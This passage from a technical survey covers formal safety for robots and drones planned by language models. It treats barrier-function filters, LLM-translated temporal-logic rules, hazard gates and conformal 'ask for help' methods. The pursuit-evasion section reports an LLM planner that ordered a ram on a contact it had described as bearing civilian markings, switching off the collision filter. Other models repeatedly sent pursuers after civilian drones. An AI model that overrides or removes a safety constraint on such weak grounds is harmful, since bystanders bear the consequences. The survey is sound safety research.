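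Another repair is to keep a single combined barrier function but replace the average with something close to the minimum. *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (2023) does this for a robot that has to satisfy several conditions at once. A plain minimum has a sharp corner wherever the nearest obstacle changes, which causes problems for methods that need a gradient. A "soft minimum" rounds off the corner:

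$$H = -\frac{1}{\kappa} \log \sum_i e^{-\kappa h_i}.$$

$H$ is never larger than the smallest $h_i$, so if $H$ is zero or more, every $h_i$ is too. With $\kappa$ at 10 per metre, a drone in the middle of the corridor has an $H$ of about 0.43 instead of 0.5. When the drone touches the left wall, $H$ is slightly below zero, whereas the weighted average was still 0.1.

This method loses some usable space. Two walls at the same distance reduce $H$ by 7 centimetres at this setting, and 1,000 obstacle points at the same distance would reduce it by 69 centimetres, enough to close a narrow passage. A larger $\kappa$ reduces the loss but makes the corner sharper again. Even with the average replaced, a suitable control is still needed, because the final command has to satisfy the condition for $H$.

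If the aim is to certify a whole set of movements, as SAGE-LLM tries to do with its cones, Arslan and Atanasov (2026), in *Control Barrier Corridors*, offer a sounder way to do it. They work out which goals a robot can safely fly towards from its current position. For a robot whose velocity is $\kappa$ times the remaining distance to its goal $x^*$ (a different $\kappa$ from the one in the soft minimum), each barrier function allows the goals that satisfy

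$$\kappa \,\nabla h_i(x) \cdot (x^* - x) \ge -\alpha h_i(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is now a constant. The robot may choose any goal that all the barrier functions allow.

In the corridor example, with both constants at 1, the permitted goals are the positions between the walls. If the drone flies towards its goal twice as fast, the formula permits only goals between 0.25 and 0.75 metres. If it flies half as fast, the formula also permits goals up to half a metre behind each wall, because the drone approaches them slowly enough to be safe at that moment. This is why Arslan and Atanasov require the robot's approach rate to match the rate at which the barrier function may shrink. They also require each barrier function to be convex. The distance to a point is convex, but a soft minimum of several convex functions often is not.

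A system like SAGE-LLM could use this by translating "evade left" into a set of goals and keeping only those inside the permitted region. It would reject the instruction if no goals remained, whereas SAGE-LLM's obstacle check rejects the whole instruction because of one bad direction. However, the system would have to recalculate the region as the drone moves, and the lower controller would have to fly towards the chosen goal in the way the proof assumes.

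The most complete repair is to put an ordinary filter on the final command. *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments* (Sankaranarayanan, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) presents one for a four-legged robot. A laser scanner supplies the obstacle points, a soft minimum combines them into one barrier function, and the filter changes the velocity command just before it reaches the leg controller. The safe region around the robot is longer in one direction than the other, so the safe distance changes when the robot turns. The filter's condition includes a term for this change over time, and a proof for SAGE-LLM would need a similar term for its changing weights.

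Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested the filter underground with unsafe target positions, sudden errors in the robot's estimate of its own location, and moving obstacles, and report that it worked reliably. The unsafe targets are the closest match to a bad instruction from a language model. The proof assumes that obstacles are stationary, so it doesn't cover the tests with moving ones. Those tests are evidence that the filter reacts quickly enough in practice.

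In SAGE-LLM, a filter in this position would check both the pursuit policy and the avoidance controller. The drone's safety would then no longer depend on the theorem about mixed controls or on the planner's commands.

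## What if the language model also sets the safety rules?

A filter on the final command makes a bad plan much less dangerous, but the filter can only enforce the rule it contains. In most designs so far, engineers wrote that rule. Other designs let the language model write it, choose it or fill in its numbers, so that a robot can follow safety instructions no engineer anticipated, such as keeping quiet near a patient's bed.

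If the language model also sets the safety rules, the guarantee covers only the step from the rules to the motion. Suppose someone tells a drone to stay well clear of the school, and a language model turns this into the barrier function $h = d - 30$, where $d$ is the distance to the school building in metres. On the usual assumptions, an engineer can prove that the drone never comes within 30 metres of the building. No proof shows that 30 metres is "well clear", that the playground doesn't count as part of the school, or that the model picked the right building on the map. Researchers can only test the translation from instruction to rule, by having a model translate many sentences and comparing the results with what people meant.

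### From a sentence to a rule

For rules about time and order, engineers often use temporal logic. In one version, signal temporal logic (STL), "stay below 10 metres for the next minute" becomes

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,60]}\,(\text{altitude} < 10),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and the brackets give the time interval in seconds. Software can check a planned flight against this formula. Language models are good at writing such formulas but still make mistakes, as Ferrando, in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, points out.

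Some of the mistakes come from ambiguity in the original instruction. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) warns that a formula may miss the intended requirement if the translator ignores this ambiguity. For example, "avoid the school and the park during lessons" could require the drone to avoid the park all day or only during lessons. Each reading gives a valid formula, so a filter could perfectly enforce the wrong one.

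Even a short formula can be hard to get right. One of the rules in *VASO* (2026), a system for verifying robot skills, covers what a wheeled robot should do about obstacles:

`F obstacle_observed -> turn_left | turn_right`

Under the usual conventions, F means "at some point", and a condition without a time operator applies to the first moment. So the formula requires the robot to turn at the start of any run in which an obstacle appears later, which was probably not the intention. Another VASO rule requires the robot to stop right after it observes a person. If the camera misses the person, the robot can drive into them without breaking the rule. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes the general problem that a formally valid plan can miss the user's meaning when the conditions that trigger a rule don't match the real situation.

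Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, measured how much the translation matters. They expanded 203 safety rules for chemistry laboratories into 812 examples and trained a language model to turn each one into fields, such as the substances involved, the actions covered and the condition to check. Software then compiled the fields into a monitor that could pass, change or block the actions of a simulated laboratory robot. On rules from sources that the model hadn't trained on, the averages were:

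| Translator | Condition exactly right | Unsafe events | False interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 11.4% | 39.5% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 19.6% | 28.7% | 7.5% |
| Full LabGuard translator | 23.1% | 23.8% | 6.2% |

All three versions had monitors, so the fall in unsafe events came from better translation rather than added enforcement. Exact match is a strict standard, because two differently written conditions can mean the same thing. But even with the best translator, the rate of unsafe events was still 23.8%. The compiler rejects badly formed rules, but it can't detect a well-formed rule with the wrong condition.

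A second language model can check the first. In *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), one model extracts the goal and the forbidden areas from a description and writes code for a controller-design tool, and another model validates the code. This method solved many more problems than using a language model as the solver. However, in one reported failure, the first model extracted the wrong specification, so the tool designed a controller for the wrong problem. According to the paper, the method has no formal guarantees.

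A translator can also decline to answer. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to bound how often the system accepts a wrong formula. This bound is stronger than a test score, but it doesn't show that any particular formula is right.

### Keeping the rules away from the model

The simplest way to avoid these errors is to fix the rules before the flight. *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) describes a drone whose language model writes the whole mission plan at once. The plan is a list of calls to a fixed set of tools, such as taking off to 5 metres and then flying forward 3 metres. Software runs the calls in order and returns to the model only if a call fails.

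An independent service checks every motion command against a permitted altitude range and a geofence around the take-off point. If a command specifies an altitude outside the range, the service substitutes the nearest permitted one. If a command would cross the geofence, the service cancels it and reports the failure to the planner. Because the check is plain geometry, engineers can verify it without knowing anything about the language model. But Uysal and colleagues don't present a proof for the drone's motion. Such a proof would also have to account for factors such as braking distance and wind.

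They tried the system in simulation on 108 prompts, including 8 requests for a safety violation. They describe this as a preliminary study of how the system behaves and fails, and report no success rates. Simple numerical instructions gave the most reliable plans. In missions with several dependent steps, an undetected failure in one step could ruin the rest.

Correcting a command can also create a new danger. Suppose the planner orders the drone to climb to 60 metres and then fly forward over a 50-metre building, but the altitude limit is 40 metres. The service lowers the climb to 40 metres. It then allows the forward command, which stays inside the geofence, and because neither limit covers obstacles, the drone flies into the building. Cancelling the climb, as the service does with geofence violations, would at least have sent the problem back to the planner.

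A system with temporal-logic rules can check the whole plan instead of one command at a time. *SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) addresses hallucinations by language models that plan for physical machines. It first grounds the task in its physical setting, then treats the safety and timing requirements as logical specifications and formally verifies the model's output against them. For a drone mission, this can mean checking that the drone would make its stops in the right order, on time and without hitting obstacles. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) also checks a model's plan for contradictions with its signal temporal logic specifications before software computes the controls.

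A check like this can prove that the plan satisfies the formula, but only for the motion it assumes. For example, if a drone has to reach a point 500 metres away within a minute, a plan to fly at 10 metres per second passes with 10 seconds to spare. If a headwind cuts the drone's ground speed to 8 metres per second, the flight takes 62.5 seconds and breaks the rule.

### Letting the model look for hazards

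Fixed rules don't protect against hazards that nobody wrote a rule for. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) therefore use a language model to look for hazards, while people write the rules that deal with them. Their system, SafeGate, handles a command as follows.

1. The language model examines the task, the surroundings and the person being served, and looks for four kinds of hazard at each level: physical, psychological, operational and consequential. It also lists important missing information, such as what a bottle contains.
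2. Software matches each hazard to a template written by people. A template contains conditions that must always hold, conditions that must hold before particular actions, and conditions that stop the robot.
3. A fixed decision procedure rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented. It defers the command if important information is missing or a hazard has no template. Otherwise it authorises the command.
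4. For an authorised command, software combines the templates into a contract. It checks the robot's plan against the contract by working through the plan's actions on paper, so to speak, and monitors the same conditions while the robot acts.

Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with two systems based on safety constraints, SELP and RoboGuard, on a benchmark of 230 commands. All three used GPT-4o. SafeGate authorised 92.8% of the safe commands and none of the 100 unsafe ones. SELP authorised 85.5% of the safe commands and 26% of the unsafe ones, and RoboGuard authorised 74.7% of the safe commands and 39% of the unsafe ones. GPT-4o on its own also authorised no unsafe commands, but it authorised only 51.8% of the safe ones. So the main benefit of SafeGate's added structure over GPT-4o alone was that it blocked fewer safe commands.

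SafeGate did worse with ambiguous commands, where the right answer was to ask for more information. It deferred only 28.3% of them, while GPT-4o alone deferred 91.3%. A score of zero on 100 unsafe commands is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

In another test, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in simulated homes, while RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. This shows that fixed rules can miss hazards that come from missing information or from the state a robot leaves a room in. But a system that refused every command would also have blocked all 30. Obi and colleagues report only qualitative results for their tests with a real robot.

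The decision procedure always gives the same answer for the same list of hazards, and the plan check can show that a plan meets its contract in the software's model of the world, but neither checks the list itself. If the language model overlooks a hazard, no template applies, the contract has no condition for it, and the command is authorised by default.

### Letting instructions fill in the rule

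*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a system that lets the user add safety rules while a wheeled robot is working. GPT-4o turns the user's instruction into a form with five fields: the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance, a speed limit and a turning-rate limit. Image-recognition software then finds the object and marks its position on the robot's map.

Each rule has a safety function that is positive when the robot obeys the rule. For "be extra careful near the stairs", the function is the larger of two numbers: the robot's distance from the marked area, which is negative inside it, and the amount by which the robot is below its speed limit. Suppose the form sets a limit of 0.3 metres per second and no extra buffer. A robot 1 metre from the marked area may drive at 0.8 metres per second, because the larger number is 1. If it is 0.1 metres inside the area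 at that speed, the numbers are −0.1 and −0.5, so it is breaking the rule. If it slows to 0.2 metres per second, the second number becomes 0.1 and it is allowed to be there.

The filter combines the rules by taking their minimum, so the robot has to obey every one. It then tries random series of commands in a short simulation, looks for the one with the largest worst-case margin, and takes over if the planner's command would leave too little margin.

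Feng and colleagues gave GPT-4o 12 instructions five times each. It filled in the form correctly 52 times and asked for clarification the other 8 times, so it never produced a wrong rule without warning. That is a good result, but the sample is very small. If each instruction counts as a single test, the true error rate on new instructions could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

In simulation with perfect sensing, the robot obeyed the spoken rule in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the type of rule, compared with 0% to 80% with a filter that only prevented collisions. It reached its goal while obeying all its rules in 60% of runs with vague instructions and 92% of runs with instructions not to go under something. Most failures were timeouts, often because the software had marked too large an area as forbidden. The path planner also knew about the forbidden areas, so the results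 aren't due to the filter alone. In a real office, a small robot obeyed an instruction not to go under a standing desk, but with only collision avoidance, it tried to take a shortcut underneath.

Feng and colleagues state that their filter doesn't formally guarantee continued safety, because it looks only a short time ahead and samples commands at random. Both the translation and the motion in this system have therefore been tested but not formally verified.

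Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, do prove something about the motion. Their example is a car that has to stay in its lane on a slippery road. A language model turns the driver's instructions into a safe set and an initial belief about the road, including how uncertain it is. From these, software calculates $\Psi$, the probability that the car stays in the safe set for a given number of future time steps. With a risk tolerance of $\epsilon$, every command has to satisfy

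$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Psi_{k+1}] - \Psi_k}{\Delta t} \ge -a\,\big(\Psi_k - (1-\epsilon)\big),$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step and $a$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

This is a barrier condition with $\Psi - (1-\epsilon)$ in place of $h$. For example, if the driver accepts a 10% risk, the current probability is 0.95, $a$ is 0.5 and the time step is 1 second, the expected probability may fall to 0.925 but no lower. By the theorem, if the probability starts above 0.9 and every command meets the condition, the expected value of $\Psi$ never drops below 0.9. Because this is an average over possible runs, the probability in a particular run can be lower.

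This method also makes the language model's job easier. Suppose $e$ is the car's distance from the centre of the lane and the limit is 2 metres. Both $2 - |e|$ and $4 - e^2$ describe this safe set correctly. With an ordinary CBF and $\gamma$ at 1 per second, however, a car 1 metre off centre could drift outwards at up to 1 metre per second under the first formula and 1.5 under the second. Wang and colleagues' method gives the same result for both formulas because only the boundary of the safe set matters.

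The language model's mistakes still affect the proof through the belief about the road. If a driver says that an icy road is dry and the model sets its initial belief accordingly, $\Psi$ will be too high and the car can be in much more danger than calculated. Wang and colleagues have a second language model correct such mistakes using data from earlier runs, and report that this works in simulated lane keeping. However, the correction only helps in later runs.

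### A planner that can switch off a protection

In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026), a language model decides whether a safety rule applies. In the paper's simulation, four pursuers defend an area against up to four intruders. A separate language-model planner directs each team and sees only what that team's robots can see.

Every 3 or 5 simulated seconds, the planner gives each robot a role and a one-sentence reason for it. An intruder can attack or evade. A pursuer can have one of four roles:

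- DEFEND: guard a point on the edge of the area.
- RECON: search a part of the arena that the team hasn't seen recently.
- CAPTURE: surround an intruder with at least one other pursuer, without touching it.
- NEUTRALIZE: ram an intruder, which removes both robots from the game.

An MPC controller turns the role into a command by planning 2 seconds ahead. A filter then adjusts the command to keep the robots apart, using the barrier function

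$$h = \frac{p \cdot v}{\|p\|} + \sqrt{\alpha_{\max}\,(\|p\| - D_{\text{safe}})},$$

where $p$ and $v$ are the relative position and velocity of two robots, $D_{\text{safe}}$ is the required distance and $\alpha_{\max}$ reflects how hard they can brake. The first term is negative when the robots approach each other, and the square root is the fastest approach that the filter allows. With $\alpha_{\max}$ at 10 metres per second squared and 10 metres to spare, for example, the limit is 10 metres per second, the same as in the earlier braking example.

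This constraint always applies between pursuers. CAPTURE also keeps a pursuer away from the intruders, but NEUTRALIZE removes that constraint. Both roles use the same interception controller, so a single word from the language model determines whether the filter prevents or allows a collision. Dropping the constraint makes sense for a pursuer that is supposed to ram its target, but according to the main text, the filter drops it entirely for that pursuer, so it would also give no protection to another drone nearby.

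Even the active constraints are not guaranteed to hold, because the filter can violate them at a penalty. This ensures that the filter always finds a command, but it also allows the robots to come too close.

Acharya and colleagues ran 80 games per model with four intruders or fewer. In each game, the same model directed both teams. The averages over both planning intervals were:

| Planner | Rammings per game | Captures per game | Games with a breach | Games unfinished after 60 seconds |
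|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 35.0% | 28 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 50.0% | 12 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.53 | 0.40 | 23.8% | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.06 | 0.25 | 25.0% | 27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.03 | 0.56 | 52.5% | 3 |
| Simple fixed rules | 0.03 | 1.08 | 28.8% | 22 |

The models differed widely in how they used their power to drop the constraint. Llama rammed about ten times as often as Claude, yet intruders got through in more than half of its games. The fixed rules, which assigned roles mostly by distance, prevented breaches better than three of the five language models. GPT-5 Nano had the lowest breach rate, but more than half of its games ran out of time. It is also hard to tell good defence from weak attack when the same model controls both sides. Replanning every 5 seconds instead of 3 made no consistent difference to the breach rate.

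A sixth model, Qwen3-30B, often gave answers in the wrong format, and Acharya and colleagues left it out of their comparison. After repeated failures, the software gave the pursuers the DEFEND role until the next decision. This default is sensible because it keeps the separation constraint on.

In a second experiment, the planner also had to recognise its targets from pictures. Each contact had a 70% chance of being a hostile drone and a 15% chance each of being a bird or a harmless civilian drone. Birds caused almost no errors, but Gemini sent a pursuer after a civilian drone 134 times in 80 games, and the other two models also made this mistake.

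In one case, Claude described a contact as having civilian markings that didn't match a hostile drone, but still ordered a pursuer to ram it on the grounds that "a single neutralize action is most efficient to resolve the ambiguity". The filter didn't intervene because the order had removed the constraint that would have prevented the collision.

People can also make mistakes when putting a rule into words, as a small error in the prompt shows. The prompt describes a capture as worth 2 points more than a ramming, but the scoring system gives 2 points for a capture and 1 for a ramming.

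Acharya and colleagues call the simulation "intentionally low-fidelity" and don't claim that it represents real robots. It is two-dimensional, with perfect detection inside each robot's field of view and no wind or communication delay. The models were also small or fairly old by late 2026. Newer ones may identify targets better, but the filter would depend on the planner's choice in the same way with any model.

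### Tightening and loosening

The argument for adjustable rules is that engineers can't list every hazard in advance. A collision filter wouldn't stop a robot from going under a standing desk, for example, and SafeGate's tests included many dangers that its competitors' rules didn't cover. But a wrong adjustment can remove a protection that was working. Du and Chan argue that, for a machine that can hurt someone, limiting the language model's errors matters more than improving its average behaviour.

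The two kinds of adjustment don't carry the same risk, though. If the model adds an unnecessary restriction, the robot may be slow or get stuck. If it removes a necessary one, the robot may hit someone. A designer can therefore let the planner tighten the rules as much as it likes but loosen them only within limits set in advance. For a buffer distance, this takes one line:

$$b = \max(b_{\min},\, b_{\text{LLM}}).$$

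Suppose engineers set a minimum distance of 2 metres from pedestrians. If the language model outputs 5 metres, the drone keeps 5 metres away, but if it outputs half a metre, the drone still keeps 2 metres away. A proof for the 2-metre rule therefore holds whatever the model outputs, as long as the filter can always enforce that rule.

Feng and colleagues' robot already works partly like this. Its instructions can only add restrictions to the basic collision rule, because the filter takes the minimum of all the safety functions. VASO has global rules for all plans, such as a maximum altitude of 10 for its drone, and separate rules for each skill.

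Temporal-logic rules need a more general check. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) tests whether a rule written by a language model complies with fixed safety restrictions. Software can do this by converting both into automata, simple machines that accept or reject sequences of events, and checking that the new rule accepts no sequence that the restrictions reject. If the fixed altitude limit is 10 metres, a new rule of "below 8 metres" passes and "below 12 metres" fails. A rule that passes can't permit anything the restrictions forbid, but it can still be a poor translation of what the user asked for.

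Tightening the safety rules during a flight can also cause problems. Suppose a drone is 3 metres from a pedestrian when the language model raises the buffer from 3 to 5 metres. The drone hasn't moved, but it is now outside its safe set, with $h$ at −2 metres. With $\gamma$ at 1 per second, the filter requires it to back away at 2 metres per second, which may be impossible if there is a wall behind it. Du and Chan note that researchers have largely not analysed what happens to stability when a language model switches modes or gets a constraint wrong.

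One solution is to let the filter break the model's rule, at a penalty, but never the engineers' rule:

$$\min_{u,\,\epsilon}\; \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 + \lambda \epsilon^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h_{\text{fixed}} \ge -\gamma h_{\text{fixed}}, \quad \dot h_{\text{LLM}} \ge -\gamma h_{\text{LLM}} - \epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the amount by which the filter relaxes the model's rule, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for doing so. If the model's rule requires 5 metres of clearance from both walls of an 8-metre corridor, no position satisfies it. With a heavy penalty, the drone drifts towards the middle and keeps 4 metres from each wall. The proof for the fixed rule still holds because the fixed rule's condition contains no $\epsilon$.

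In the pursuit game, a preset limit could allow NEUTRALIZE only against a target that a person or a separate classifier has confirmed as hostile, and drop the separation constraint only for that target. This would have blocked the order to ram the drone with civilian markings, unless the confirmation was also wrong. But an intruder might get through while the system waits for confirmation.

Limits on loosening the rules also don't help when a rule is too weak and the model fails to tighten it. As with LLM-Land's buffer, a proof for the 2-metre minimum stays valid even when a pedestrian needs more room, and any extra room depends on the language model's judgement.

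## Can the language model itself be given a guarantee?

Preset limits stop a language model from loosening a safety rule too far, but they don't improve its decisions. Some researchers have tried to prove something about the decisions themselves, though each result is weaker than the guarantee a safety filter can give. The most developed method makes the planner ask a person for help when several actions look plausible, and it can guarantee how often the right action is among those the planner considers. Another method treats the model's mistakes as a limited disturbance to the controller below. A proof about training shows that bad advice from a language model need not change which policy is best.

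### Asking a person

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system for instructions that may be ambiguous. If someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, the robot should ask which one. KnowNo's language model first writes four possible next steps, and software adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then picks one of the five, and the probability it gives each option serves as its confidence in that option.

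Language models are often confident and wrong, so KnowNo doesn't take these probabilities at face value. It uses conformal prediction to set a confidence threshold from cases where the right answer is known. For each of these calibration cases, software computes a score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. A high score means that the model considered the right option unlikely. With $N$ cases and a permitted error rate of $\epsilon$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

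$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil.$$

With 99 cases and a permitted error rate of 10%, $k$ is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.8. In a new situation, the planner keeps every option with a score of 0.8 or less, which means a confidence of at least 0.2. If a drone's planner assigns a confidence of 0.55 to passing a building on the left, 0.30 to passing it on the right and 0.15 to climbing over it, two options remain and the drone asks. If the planner assigns 0.85 to the left, only that option remains and the drone goes left without asking.

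The proof is a counting argument. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, and when it is, the set contains the right option.

This argument doesn't require a good language model. With a worse model, the robot keeps more options and needs help more often. In kitchen-robot tasks with a target success rate of 85%, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 both reached the right plan 87% of the time, but GPT-3.5 needed help in 86% of cases and PaLM 2 in 67%.

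*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reports a more extreme case. With a 95% target, a small untrained planner in a grid world kept all six possible actions at every step. It met the target only because a person made every decision. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the share of steps that needed help to 12.7%. The paper's training method, which penalizes keeping a wrong action alongside the right one, reduced it to 9.7%, but about half of the missions still required asking a person at least once.

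KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes every relevant object, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a real robot arm that sorted toy food according to someone's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. The arm succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help, but it needed help in 92% of the trials.

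*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can do whatever the planner chooses. A learned policy proposes ten movements, a learned simulator predicts their results, and a language model describes each result in words. The planner then uses conformal prediction to narrow down these descriptions and a "none of the above" option. If one movement remains, the robot executes it. If several options remain, it asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movements, and the policy learns from the corrections. The researchers then have to recalibrate the threshold, because they set it for the old policy.

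Yuan and colleagues report that their method, calibrated on 80 cases, met its 85% target in simulation and on a real arm. They used 40 test cases, which is too few to check that rate precisely. For example, a result of 34 out of 40 is 85%, but it would fit a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 94%. The theorem assumes that the descriptions match what the movements would really do, so it doesn't cover errors in the learned simulator.

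*CPNav* (2026) brings the same method to navigation. It calibrates a model's choice of movements while a robot searches unfamiliar surroundings for an object.

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the percentage in these guarantees is an average. Suppose four out of five flights are over open country, where the right action is in the set 97.5% of the time, and the rest are over a city, where the figure is 60%. The average is 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds even though the set misses the right action 40% of the time over the city.

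The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. If one set of 99 cases is unusually easy, the threshold will be too strict and will leave out the right action too often. With 99 cases, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. Ren and colleagues use 400 cases and a more cautious threshold, so that the target holds with 99% confidence for the set they collected.

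### Ten steps in a row

A robot rarely needs just one decision. If a plan has ten independent steps and each is right 95% of the time, the whole plan is right only

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

of the time. Reaching 95% for the whole plan would take about 99.5% at each step. With a permitted error rate of 0.5%, the formula for $k$ needs at least 199 calibration cases, because with fewer, $k$ is larger than the number of scores. The steps usually aren't independent either. What a robot sees at step five depends on what it did at step four, so the steps of one mission don't count as separate cases in the ranking argument.

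Ren and colleagues' solution is to treat a whole mission as one case and score it by its worst step:

$$s = 1 - \min_t f_t,$$

where $f_t$ is the model's confidence in the right action at step $t$. If these confidences are 0.9, 0.7, 0.25 and 0.8, the mission's score is 0.75. The software ranks missions instead of steps and sets the threshold as before. When a new mission's worst step is within the threshold, all its other steps are too. With 99 calibration missions and a permitted error rate of 10%, the right action is therefore in the set at every step in at least 90% of new missions. The robot can apply the threshold one step at a time, without knowing what comes later.

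The robot asks more questions, because a threshold based on worst steps keeps more options at every step. Calibration also takes more work. Ren and colleagues took about 4 hours to label 400 cases for tasks with several steps, compared with 1.5 hours for single decisions. New missions must also be similar in length to the calibration missions. A threshold calibrated on five-step deliveries provides no guarantee for a twenty-step search, which has more chances to go wrong.

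### When the other side adapts

The ranking argument works only if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change any of the probabilities. An opponent can break this assumption on purpose.

Suppose engineers calibrate a pursuer's planner on recordings of a target, and the target turns behind a building in 10% of them. The planner's set of actions omits the right one mainly in those cases. If the target's operator notices, the target can turn behind a building every time. The planner's error rate could then rise from 10% to nearly 100%, although nobody has changed the planner or the threshold. More recordings of the target's old behaviour wouldn't prevent this.

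The assumption can fail even when nobody is hostile. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away as the car gets closer. Software predicts the pedestrian's path, and conformal prediction adds a tube around the prediction that should contain the real path 90% of the time. The car then plans a route around the tube. But the pedestrian reacts differently to the new route, so the recordings used to calibrate the tube no longer apply. When the researchers calibrated only once, the share of paths that stayed inside the tube fell to nearly zero.

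Their repair is to recalibrate after every change of plan and to widen the tube in advance:

$$r_{\text{new}} = q + \beta \,\|\pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}}\|.$$

Here $q$ is the radius from the latest recordings, the last factor is the largest change in the car's commands, and $\beta$ is an upper bound on how strongly the pedestrian's path responds to such a change. If $q$ is 0.7 metres, the commands change by at most 0.2 metres per second, and $\beta$ is 0.5 metres for each metre per second of change, the new radius is 0.8 metres. With this method, the tube kept its 90% coverage in every round.

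A pursuer would have trouble finding a useful $\beta$. A small change in the pursuer's heading can change the target's whole path if the target waits to see which side the pursuer takes and then turns the other way. A $\beta$ large enough to allow for this would make the tube cover most of the places the target could reach. The method also needs many runs against a target that keeps reacting in the same way, and few opponents would do that.

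Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested a drone flying among five others, none of them hostile, that had learned to avoid collisions. Every method they compared avoided all collisions, including the ones without a valid guarantee, and they attribute this to the other drones' cooperative training. Reachability analysis is safer to rely on against a real opponent, because it doesn't depend on the opponent's past behaviour.

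A pursuer that has no time to ask for help can't simply stop either, because refusing to act can itself cause an accident in a fast-moving vehicle (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025, *From Refusal to Recovery*).

### Assuming that large errors are rare

Du and Chan's approach needs no questions. In their two-timescale model, the language model sends parameters to a fast controller, and Du and Chan split these parameters into an ideal value and an error:

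$$\theta = \theta^* + \delta, \qquad P(\|\delta\| > \varepsilon) \le \beta(\varepsilon).$$

The function $\beta$, unrelated to the $\beta$ in the pedestrian example, limits how often the error exceeds a given size $\varepsilon$. Another assumption is that the controller's command changes by at most $L$ times the error in the parameters. The last is that the inner loop is input-to-state stable, which means that a limited disturbance can push it only a limited distance off course.

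For example, suppose a drone's controller sets its vertical speed to 0.5 per second times the distance to its target altitude. The ideal altitude is 20 metres, but the language model outputs 23. At any given height, the commanded speed is off by $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ metres per second, so $L$ is 0.5 per second. A drone that starts at 20 metres climbs towards 23, so the model's 3-metre error never takes it more than 3 metres from the ideal altitude.

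Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, because each system must supply its own evidence for the assumptions. They also observe that surveys of several application areas, from autonomous driving to communication networks, contain no stability analysis based on a bound on the language model's errors.

The first step is to measure the error, which requires an ideal answer to compare with. An engineer may be able to name the best altitude, but often there is no single best answer. If a drone can pass a building equally well on either side, a formula that treats left as ideal would count going right as a larger error than flying straight at the building.

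Engineers also need to test for rare large errors. To show with 95% confidence that the altitude is off by more than 3 metres in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers, they would need about 3,000 test answers without such an error. The tests have to cover the conditions in which the drone will fly. Asking about the same scene 3,000 times doesn't count, because the model may misread it the same way each time. Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean about one large error an hour, because a model that answers every three seconds gives 1,200 answers an hour.

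The engineers also need $L$, which is easy to find for a simple altitude controller but has no clear meaning when the parameter selects a mode. If mode 1 is "hover" and mode 2 is "land", the mode numbers differ by 1, but that difference doesn't measure how differently the drone behaves. SAGE-LLM's planner also picks from a list of instructions, so its errors are hard to measure as differences between numbers. The last measurement is the longest gap between answers, including failed calls and retries, because the drone keeps following a bad answer until a better one arrives.

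A system that passes all these tests has a bound on how far it strays from its ideal behaviour. Whether that bound is tight enough for safety depends on how much room the system has. The drone in the example could fly up to 3 metres too high, which is harmless under an open sky but not under a bridge at 22 metres.

### Bad advice in training

When a language model helps only with training, its mistakes could teach the policy something wrong. Hounwanou and colleagues use a language model to divide a task into subgoals and to score, from 0 to 1, how close the robot is to the current subgoal. The training algorithm adds a bonus based on these scores to the ordinary reward.

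A careless bonus can do harm. If a drone earned points for every move towards its target and lost none for moving away, it could collect points all day by flying back and forth. Hounwanou and colleagues instead use a method called potential-based shaping, in which the bonus for a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

$\Phi$, the potential, is the model's score times a constant. $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

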